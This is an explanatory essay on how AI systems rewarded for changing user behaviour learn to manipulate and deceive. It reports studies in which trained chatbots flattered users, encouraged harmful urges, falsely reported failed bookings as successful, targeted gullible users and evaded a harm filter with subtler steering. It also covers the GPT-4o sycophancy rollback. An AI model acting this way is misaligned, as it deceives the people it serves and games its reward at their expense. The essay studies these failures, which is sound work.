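# Manipulation and deception by AI systems built to change behaviour

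## Nudges, persuasion, manipulation and deception

A behaviour-change system is software whose purpose or measure of success is a change in what its user does. A walking coach on a phone is one of the simplest kinds. Suppose a woman has set herself a goal of 8,000 steps a day. By seven in the evening her phone has counted 5,200, and the coach sends her the message "You are nearly at your goal." She still has 2,800 steps to go, roughly half an hour of walking. She believes the message and goes out for a walk.

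The message was false, it worked, and the walk probably did her good. It could have reached her screen in several ways. A developer may have written it to keep people opening the app, knowing that it would often be untrue. The software may have tried many messages on many users and selected this one because it led users to walk the most, without anyone choosing it for her. Or a designer may have decided that a small untruth is acceptable if it gets people moving. A rule against lying plainly covers the first case but has to be stretched to cover the second. In the third case, the designer would dispute the rule itself.

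### What the systems do and what counts as success

The psychologist B. J. Fogg began the study of computers as persuaders in 1997. He defined persuasive technology as interactive systems designed to change attitudes or behaviour without coercion or deception. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, reports that later writers dropped the exclusion of coercion and deception, and that a newer definition covers any information system that proactively affects behaviour, in or against the interests of its users.

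Many users willingly accept persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points to widespread demand for it in weight management, educational coaching and skill training. Influence alone is therefore no reason to object to a walking coach. Any objection has to concern the methods it uses or the behaviour it encourages.

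Health and wellness coaches (step counters, diet loggers, meditation apps) usually earn from subscriptions or from contracts with employers and insurers, and their makers count steps, logged meals and days in a row. Saving and investing apps earn from fees, deposits or trades, and their makers count those. Companion apps, which are chatbots sold as a friend, partner or confidant, earn from subscriptions, and the natural measures for them are returning users and time in conversation. Feeds depend on attention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes recommender systems that optimise for clicks and watch time, and chatbots trained to raise human raters' approval. General assistants belong here too, since people use them as counsellors and companions and to help choose life goals, roles that Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expected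 them to take on in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*.

Steps stand in for health, deposits for financial security, and a thumbs-up for good advice. A proxy reward is a measurable quantity like these that a system learns to raise in place of the benefit it stands for.

The software can choose which message to send, when to send it, and what happens by default if the user does nothing. Increasingly, it can also hold a conversation, which makes more difference than the other three. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons for this. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, it can influence a user over a long period in steps too small to notice, and people review at most a small fraction of its exchanges with users.

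### Six forms of influence

The same evening reminder can take any of these forms.

| Form of influence | How it works | The walking coach's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine and reject | "You have 2,800 steps left, about half an hour. Last week you noted that you sleep better after an evening walk." |
| Nudge | Changes how options appear, without removing any or much altering their cost | "Your 7 pm walk is in the calendar. Tap to remove it." |
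| Hypernudge | A nudge that software personalises and keeps adjusting from data about the user | The same reminder, but it arrives at 6.52, because her records show that she goes out if it comes just after she closes her work email |
| Manipulation | Gets round the person's reasoning instead of engaging it | "Everyone else on your team has finished. Don't be the one who lets them down." |
| Deception | Causes a false belief, by a false statement, a misleading true one or an omission | "You are nearly at your goal," at 5,200 of 8,000 |
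| Coercion | Closes off or penalises the alternatives until only one is reasonable | "Reach 8,000 by midnight or your health cover ends." |

A true statement can deceive. "You have walked further than at this time yesterday" may be true but useless to a woman who spent yesterday in bed with flu. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to stop you from flying and accurately tells you about recent crashes. Like El-Sayed and colleagues, they treat deception as a special case of manipulation. The team message shows why manipulation and deception are not the same, since every word of it could be true.

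Many definitions of deception require the deceiver to act deliberately, including the one in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026). Under these definitions, software that learned to say "nearly at your goal" by trial and error has deceived nobody. The definition in the table uses "causes" and depends on the resulting belief, not on whether the act was deliberate, so that it doesn't automatically exclude such learned behaviour.

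Dark patterns are a closely related concept. They are design features that steer users towards what benefits the provider and away from what the users intend. For example, a service may let users subscribe with one tap but make them phone to cancel.

Real messages mix these forms of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. They also note that a sound argument is not rational persuasion if the listener can't follow its terms. A coach that quotes hazard ratios to a user who doesn't know what they are relies on the authority of evidence without giving the user any they can understand.

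### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is what the manipulative method itself does to a person's autonomy or the soundness of their thinking. Outcome harm results from what the person then believes or does. On their account, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. Good arguments for a healthier diet may lead someone into an eating disorder, and advice to track calories may help one person but endanger another who is already underweight.

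The woman with the walking coach has suffered process harm even if the walk was good for her. Whether she has also suffered outcome harm depends on facts outside the message, such as whether she has a bad knee or turns back after ten minutes because she thought she was nearly done.

Akbulut and colleagues measured process harm and outcome harm separately in an experiment with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or, in the control group, read information cards. For process harm, they counted manipulative cues, which are identifiable tactics such as an appeal to guilt or a false claim of urgency. For outcome harm, they measured how far people's beliefs and behaviour moved. How often the model used the cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. They acknowledge that the second measure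 only loosely approximates harm, because good arguments may change people's minds as well as bad ones, and the experiment could not ethically inflict real harm. Still, the result suggests that neither measure should be substituted for the other. Laws tend to focus on outcomes (European Union rules on manipulative AI require significant harm, or its likelihood), while a developer testing a model before release can observe only the process.

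### Must manipulation be hidden?

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, so which coaching messages count as manipulation depends on the definition. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as intentionally and covertly steering someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how she makes them. They reason that once we know about an influence, we can weigh it along with everything else. A user can discount a coach's "nearly" only if she knows that the coach rounds up her progress, and if she finds out later, she feels manipulated. The definition also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

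Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects cases that look like manipulation even though the target sees everything. In one, a father spends a whole weekend telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels. In another, a woman who works in online marketing, and knows exactly how targeting works, sees advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches and begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

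Susser and colleagues anticipated this point. They suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at concealment, and say that, strictly, a person has manipulated someone only if the target stayed unaware. Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on the target's awareness rather than on what the manipulator does. If a car buyer happens to see through a salesman's appeal to his pride, the appeal no longer counts as manipulation, though the salesman did nothing different. The requirement also suggests that users should learn to spot tricks, when it may be better to restrain the people playing them. This is a good argument against requiring successful concealment, but a weaker one against requiring an attempt at it, which Susser and colleagues also call central to their view. The marketing example counts against both requirements, because the advertiser isn't trying to hide anything.

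Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator. Someone manipulates if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he switched to "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, and the typical manipulator is a schemer. The indifference concerns only the method, so a designer may care a great deal that walking is good for the user and still manipulate her, if he picked the message for its effect and not for any reasons it shows her. Klenk thinks such manipulation is often permissible, as with parents and small children.

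Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who introduced the nudge with Richard Thaler, called an action manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Klenk replies that we often have good reasons for acting without reflection. Robert Noggle holds that manipulation induces a mistake. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), he writes that the mistake may be a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, or a weak-willed choice made under pressure. Werner notes in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) that Noggle's definition includes the intention to influence.

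These views classify the team message differently. The user can see what "Don't be the one who lets them down" is for, so on the hidden-influence view it is at most attempted manipulation. For Klenk, it is manipulation if whoever chose the message wanted the steps and didn't care whether it gave her a reason to walk. On Noggle's account, the answer depends largely on whether guilt is appropriate, which it may be if the team really loses a prize because of her.

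There is still no agreed definition of manipulation, and there may not need to be one. Sunstein has since argued that an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against manipulation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the particular feature that led someone to call an influence manipulative, then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. Counting manipulative cues comes close to this approach in practice.

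### Are nudges manipulative?

Many nudges work because people don't think about them. Patients seem more willing to have an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon who knows this can pick the wording that favours their own preference. A cafeteria manager can put the salad at eye level. If manipulation means bypassing someone's reasoning, both nudges seem manipulative.

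The usual reply is that some arrangement is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify choosing one for its effect. The surgeon has to give the figure one way or the other, or at least one way first, and something has to sit at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car, where Jones is bound to bump into other passengers but isn't entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes.

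Susser and colleagues judge each nudge separately. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it is open and helps people think, but placing salad at eye level plausibly is. They also say a manipulative nudge may still be justified if its benefit outweighs the harm. This seems the better defence of nudging, because anyone who uses it must acknowledge the harm and show that the benefit is greater.

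Hypernudges are harder to defend than ordinary nudges. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term for nudges that draw on large stores of personal data and adjust as the user responds. Faraoni cites Susser's hypothetical cafeteria, which rearranges itself for each person who walks in. The manager has to put something at eye level, but doesn't have to record what each customer has given in to before. The argument that nudges are inevitable justifies having a default, but does little to justify tailoring it to one person's weak moments.

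### Intent in a trained system

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with a mind. A coach that learned its messages from step counts doesn't obviously have one, and its designer may never have seen the message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever raises a target behaviour. Such an algorithm may well end up using influences that we would call manipulation if a person had picked them. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, that it does and so the algorithm doesn't manipulate, or that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. One could also follow Klenk and ask whether the influence shows any concern for revealing reasons. A related option is to trace the fault to a designer who took too little care.

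Klenk's view fits trained systems best, since indifference to reasons almost literally describes software that selects messages by the steps users take afterwards. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* similarly broadens the scope to all non-accidental influence. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that AI systems are not moral agents and can't literally respect or disrespect anyone. They hold that there are standards for how such systems ought to be, and that designers and users have the duty to meet them.

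Carroll and colleagues set out four axes along which notions of AI manipulation vary: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They offer no single definition.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when that behaviour raises its reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a diagram of causes from the system's choices to its reward. For the walking coach, one path runs from the message to the user's belief about how far she has left, then to her steps, and then to the reward. Because the path passes through her belief, the system has an incentive to control that belief, though it may never act on that incentive because it lacks the data or training. A chatbot can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing, so manipulation can come from the training text as well as the reward.

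A system has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition makes no claim about consciousness. It distinguishes a coach that sent one false "nearly" during random testing from a coach that relies on that message. Intent is hard to measure because the formal definitions depend on what the system expects to happen and what it values, and researchers can't simply read either from a language model. A more practical test is to change how the world responds and see whether the system adapts. If "nearly" stopped producing steps and the coach switched to another message that did, that would be some evidence of intent.

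Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware of it is unreliable, because the question itself can prompt a yes. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence that a person knows about persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. The daughter who cancelled New York fits neither description well, because nobody had reasoned with her and all her options were still open.

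Judging whether a system has caused harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. For a news feed, nobody agrees whether the comparison should be with no feed, a random one or a competitor's. Whether the resulting change is good or bad is also as much a political question as a technical one. Some researchers avoid these judgements by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reject this definition, giving the example of software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster. The software has to change what pupils believe to be useful. The same is true of any coach a user has signed up for.

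### The 1999 rule against misinforming

In 1999, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed a short set of principles for designers of persuasive technology, one of which is that the technology must not misinform people to achieve its end. Their example was a bathroom scale that shows a teenage girl less than her true weight to lower the risk of an eating disorder. They ruled out such false feedback, which is deliberately wrong information about a user's own performance or bodily state, even when the motive is kind. People expect some dishonesty from each other and have a feel for detecting it, but they have no such feel for a scale. A user who catches one device misreporting may also stop trusting other devices.

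The rule has no exception for good causes, but under a companion principle, designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes unless doing so would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. That exception leaves a gap, because an omission can also cause a false belief. A designer who may not misstate the step count might still claim permission not to explain why the message arrived at 6.52.

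Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also held designers responsible for every reasonably predictable outcome. Their scale could show a false weight only if somebody programmed it to. A coach that selects messages by how many steps users take afterwards can send false messages without anybody programming it to do so. The designer's responsibility then depends on whether it was predictable that the coach would end up selecting false messages.

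## Why systems rewarded for changing behaviour learn to mislead

A developer can often predict from the training rewards that an AI coach will end up sending false messages. If exaggeration gets people walking, a coach that learns from step counts will come to favour it.

### How a reward favours false messages

The coach's reward depends partly on how far the user thinks she has left to walk. She could open the app and see that she has done 5,200 steps, but she may well just put her shoes on without checking. She couldn't check other claims, such as "Your heart is already stronger than it was last month." If she believes a false message as readily as a true one, her step count doesn't reflect which one was true, and the coach learns to send the more encouraging one.

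When she does find out, she may stop trusting the coach or delete it, but that may happen weeks later. If the coach scores each message only by the steps she takes in the next two hours, the loss never counts against the message that caused it.

The system gets no extra reward for a message being accurate. The same is true if the reward is based on minutes of conversation or thumbs-up ratings instead of steps.

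The strength of the incentive depends on how much influence the system has. Carroll and colleagues note that a system has little to gain from trying to change people if its outputs barely affect them, but often has an incentive to try when it can influence them easily.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show when misleading the user pays. Suppose honest feedback leads her to take three walks a week. Inflated feedback leads her to take four, but each week there is a 0.1 chance that she finds out and quits for good. The inflating coach can expect 4 walks in the first week, 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 in the second, 3.24 in the third, and so on. Over H weeks that adds up to

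4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(H−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^H)

while honesty earns 3H.

| Weeks counted | Honest feedback | Inflated, 0.1 weekly chance of discovery | Inflated, 0.01 weekly chance of discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 18 | 18.7 | 23.4 |
| 7 | 21 | 20.9 | 27.2 |
| 26 | 78 | 37.4 | 92.0 |
| 52 | 156 | 39.8 | 162.8 |
| 62 | 186 | 39.9 | 185.5 |

If the chance of discovery is 0.1 each week, lying produces more expected walks in total until week 7, when honesty overtakes it. The expected total from a misled user never exceeds 40 walks, however long the coach runs. If the chance is 0.01, honesty doesn't overtake lying until week 62.

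A longer horizon therefore helps only if users discover the lies. If they never do, four walks beat three over any period. A long horizon also rewards lies that are harder to discover. Over 52 weeks, lying becomes a good strategy if the chance of discovery falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

Users differ in how often they check the coach's feedback. Over 26 weeks, inflated feedback produces 37 walks from a user with a 0.1 chance of finding out and 92 from a user with a 0.01 chance, compared with 78 for honest feedback. The coach therefore gets the most reward by being honest with the first user and lying to the second, and it needs only some clue about which is which to do so.

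The example leaves out a lot, including that honest coaches lose users too and that some people who catch a coach rounding up will keep using it. Long horizons also bring a different danger. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender can't get anyone addicted in a single step but might over many, for instance by drawing people into a long video series that they keep watching because of the time they have already put in. But many real rewards have very short horizons. A thumbs-up scores one reply, so it belongs in the first row of the table, where lying gets more reward than honesty whatever the chance of discovery.

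### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

A common way to train chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that this second model scores highly. Earlier theoretical work assumed that people see everything the system does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when they see only part of it.

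In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A user who sees no errors may conclude that the installation worked, and so prefer a failed installation with hidden errors to one with visible errors. Training on those preferences teaches the assistant to hide errors.

Their general model works the same way. A person sees some observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers whichever behaviour she believes was better. Let G be the true value to her of a sequence of events, and G_obs the value she expects given what she saw. She overestimates its value by max(0, G_obs − G). Training on her preferences maximises G_obs, which is how good the behaviour looks to her.

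Lang and colleagues proved that if the system that looks best isn't actually the best, it must have at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, where it makes people overestimate its performance more than the truly best system would. The other is overjustification, where it gives up some real value to make a good impression, as an AI coach would if it spent half of each session displaying charts of its own success. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what people see.

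The model assumes that people's choices reliably follow their beliefs, which is a generous assumption about human judgement. The problem disappears if the person both knows exactly how the system chooses its actions and reasons perfectly about the consequences. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and no user of a walking coach meets both conditions.

### Training chatbots on simulated approval

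The proof doesn't establish how quickly a real chatbot would learn to deceive, or how bad the deception would be. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment on this. The paper studies gameable feedback, which is user feedback that a system can make more positive by harmful or dishonest means.

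The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot from Meta that had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely acceptably in most of their tests. In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations with simulated users, which were language models told to take the user's point of view and score replies from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations stood in for thumbs-up ratings and the lowest-scoring sixteenth for thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot to reply more as it had in the first group and less as it had in the second, and the updated chatbot held the next batch.

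The adjustment method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from examples individually labelled good or bad. Many other methods need two answers to the same question, which thumbs-up data doesn't provide. Iterated KTO repeats the process in rounds, so if one round makes the chatbot slightly more flattering, that chatbot produces the examples for the next round.

The researchers tried this in four settings.

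| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | Encouragement to drink, gamble, steal or follow some other harmful urge | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking assistance | Replies that didn't mention that the booking tool had failed, which users couldn't see | To say the booking had succeeded, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if it hadn't tried |
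| Action advice | Replies after they had tried something harmful, because they enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with their own views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was considering taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep the theft from showing in the stock records. Problematic behaviour also rose when the researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma 2 models, including larger ones of up to 27 billion parameters.

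#### Targeting a small minority

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave gameable feedback. This is plausible for bookings, because users cannot see the failed tool call, but much less plausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore had most of the simulated therapy users reward sound advice. The chatbot also received a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot.

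Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same strategy earned the most walks over 26 weeks in the worked example. Targeting so few users also makes the harmful behaviour hard to detect, because a reviewer who samples conversations at random will mostly see good ones.

The chatbot could also learn to identify gameable users by a trait other than gullibility. In one version of the experiment, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to tell them apart by that preference. In another version, both kinds of user opened with the same messages, so the chatbot could only tell them apart as the conversation went on. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, but also in 20% of those with the others.

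The researchers also let one trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often expressed a willingness to manipulate her for her own benefit. This is weak evidence of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. But it suggests that a reviewer can't rely on such reasoning to reveal a bad motive.

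#### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in booking assistance it led to a subtler kind of manipulation. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through and instead steered users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter struggled to recognise this steering, even though it could see the failed tool calls and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from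 the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice) and one of toxic language. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of users had been gameable, there was no difference. Adding safety data improved the scores even where it hadn't made the chatbot safer.

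#### What the simulated users leave open

The experiment's main weakness is that it used simulated users instead of real people. The researchers wrote the instructions that made these users reward harmful replies, so we can't use the results to estimate how many real people would do the same. Some settings are also artificial. The booking tool fails every time, and users who try something harmful always enjoy it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they meant to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it is.

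Their best reply is that, given the 2% result, a small minority of real users with bad feedback habits would be enough. They also cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers were right. I find the reply persuasive but limited.

 It doesn't settle how large that minority is, or whether a chatbot could recognise its members from the messy signals that real people give.

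### A 2026 follow-up

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the four settings with 11 chatbots with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They made half the simulated users gameable and measured how much more harmfully each chatbot treated those users than the rest.

Exploitation appeared again, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy talk, where the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, but more in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

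Therapy talk and action advice are similar tasks, so the researchers changed the action advice task step by step to find the cause of the reversal. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The pattern came close to that of therapy talk only after they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. They interpret this to mean that larger models respond better to explicit warnings that a user is vulnerable, but are also better at noticing and exploiting an approval-seeking tone.

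Safety training offered some protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative in therapy conversations as the smallest chatbots, while chatbots of the same size that had it showed little or no exploitation. But initial tests didn't predict how exploitative a chatbot would become. Three of the Qwen chatbots started with no measurable exploitation, and one of them became more exploitative than the two smallest models in its family.

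The follow-up also casts some doubt on a claim by Williams and colleagues, who expected manipulation to emerge whatever the training method. Their version of KTO picked the ten best of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt and can reinforce only what the chatbot already says fairly often. They think this makes safety training more likely to keep working. They also found that harmless replies, such as asking the user a question, could earn high ratings. GRPO doesn't remove the incentive to mislead, but whether a chatbot acts on it depends partly on what it tries during training.

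### Competing for buyers, votes and attention

In the experiments described so far, the chatbot misleads the person it is advising. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for an audience. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two versions of each message and chose one. They saw only the messages, so they could not check them against the source material.

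El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each version. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

In the headline results, each gain came with more misleading content. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. A 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head comparisons, so a 6.3% increase in sales means the trained model's pitch won about 56.3% of the time.

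The increases in bad behaviour are relative, and most started from a low base. These are the shares of messages that showed each behaviour before and after training with text feedback:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
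| Election disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

After training, about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 social media posts contained disinformation, up from 17. In one, the model raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But disinformation from Llama fell after the same training, even though its posts also became more popular.

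The sales result is much weaker than it sounds. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation was for Llama, and it amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times, and the trained and untrained models had the same rate in two of the runs. The 6.3% gain in sales also came from the other training method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic facts, such as age and income, instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and product misrepresentation rose again, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. The safest reading is that competition for approval often increases dishonesty, but how much depends heavily on the model and the audience.

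El and Zou did test one result on people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to what the simulation had predicted. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive to people, but not that people would have rewarded the false ones. They note that real audiences may know enough to penalise a fabricated claim.

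### Are simulated users good stand-ins?

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated users. They trained versions of Llama 3.1-8B on ratings that people around the world had given to chatbots in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people, from 52 countries, talked to the trained models and to ones without this training, without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment.

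The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real people did, but they were poor at predicting individual judgements. They also chose different topics, were more swayed by a model's position on the screen, and behaved differently as a conversation went on. These findings are a reason to trust the direction of results from simulated users more than their size, and to be especially careful about results that depend on how particular users react, such as the targeting of the 2%.

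The real participants preferred the models trained on human ratings, and these models were also more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Nobody had told the participants to reward flattery, whereas Williams and colleagues had in effect told their simulated users to do so. The harm was far milder than in the therapy experiments, but the ratings pushed the models in the same direction.

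Tailoring a model to each person's ratings added little beyond training on everyone's ratings together. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of models targeting individuals, but an average over 530 people could easily hide a few whom a model had learned to exploit.

### Training on real users

Companies were already training chatbots on the reactions of real users before most of these experiments. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did it with its app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

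Chai trained a small model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply, and whether she would accept the reply without asking for another. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the small model picked the one with the highest score. In a 30-day test on groups of at least 10,000 new users, selecting for both signals raised the share still using the app on day 30 by 30.3%, compared with the same chatbot without selection. Selecting only for continued conversation raised it by 12.1%.

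Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention. They didn't measure honesty or the users' wellbeing, so the study can't show whether the chatbots became more deceptive. It does show that the commercial incentive is real and that a company can act on it cheaply. Chai labelled the last reply before a user left as a failure, so a reply telling a user to get some sleep would count as a failure if she took the advice.

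#### Meta's test with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could put a heart on a reply, and did for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts as the feedback signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week.

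They trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward alongside those for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3), and gave each at least a million prompts from real users. Compared with the version with no weight on hearts, the middle version received 9.7% more hearts and the strongest version 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, and safety scores also fell.

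The chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye more frequently. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely to get one. In the strongest version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said it turn after turn to users who hadn't tried to leave.

Unwanted goodbyes are more a nuisance than a deception. But because the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, the result is the clearest evidence from real users that rewarding a reaction produces behaviour that earns the reaction without helping anyone. Chai's reward would probably have made goodbyes rarer, since they tend to come just before a user leaves. Neither reward depends on whether the user wants to stop talking.

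#### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

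The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and thought each change might have contributed. The case is therefore weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings than Meta's test is about hearts, though the resulting behaviour was much more serious.

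OpenAI's first explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a comment collected in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

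Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trials measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up was likely to do well in such a trial, whether or not its advice had improved.

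## False feedback given for the user's own good

Suppose the walking coach's maker earns nothing extra when people open the app and only wants them to be healthier. The user wants to be healthier too. The coach may still get her to walk more by telling her that she is nearly at her goal when she isn't.

Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, named this practice "benevolent deception", meaning deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argued that researchers had focused on eradicating malicious deception and ignored the helpful kind, partly because both carried a stigma. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* links that stigma to the designer Dieter Rams, whose widely admired principles treat honesty as part of good design.

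The phrase "as well as the developer" sets a loose standard, since a lie that keeps a user walking may also keep her subscribed. Shim and Arkin (2016), who studied robots working with elderly people, use the term "other-oriented" for robot deception meant to benefit humans. Under both definitions, the deceiver judges what counts as a benefit. A stated good intention proves little, because the chatbots that researchers trained on simulated approval also described their harmful advice as good for the user.

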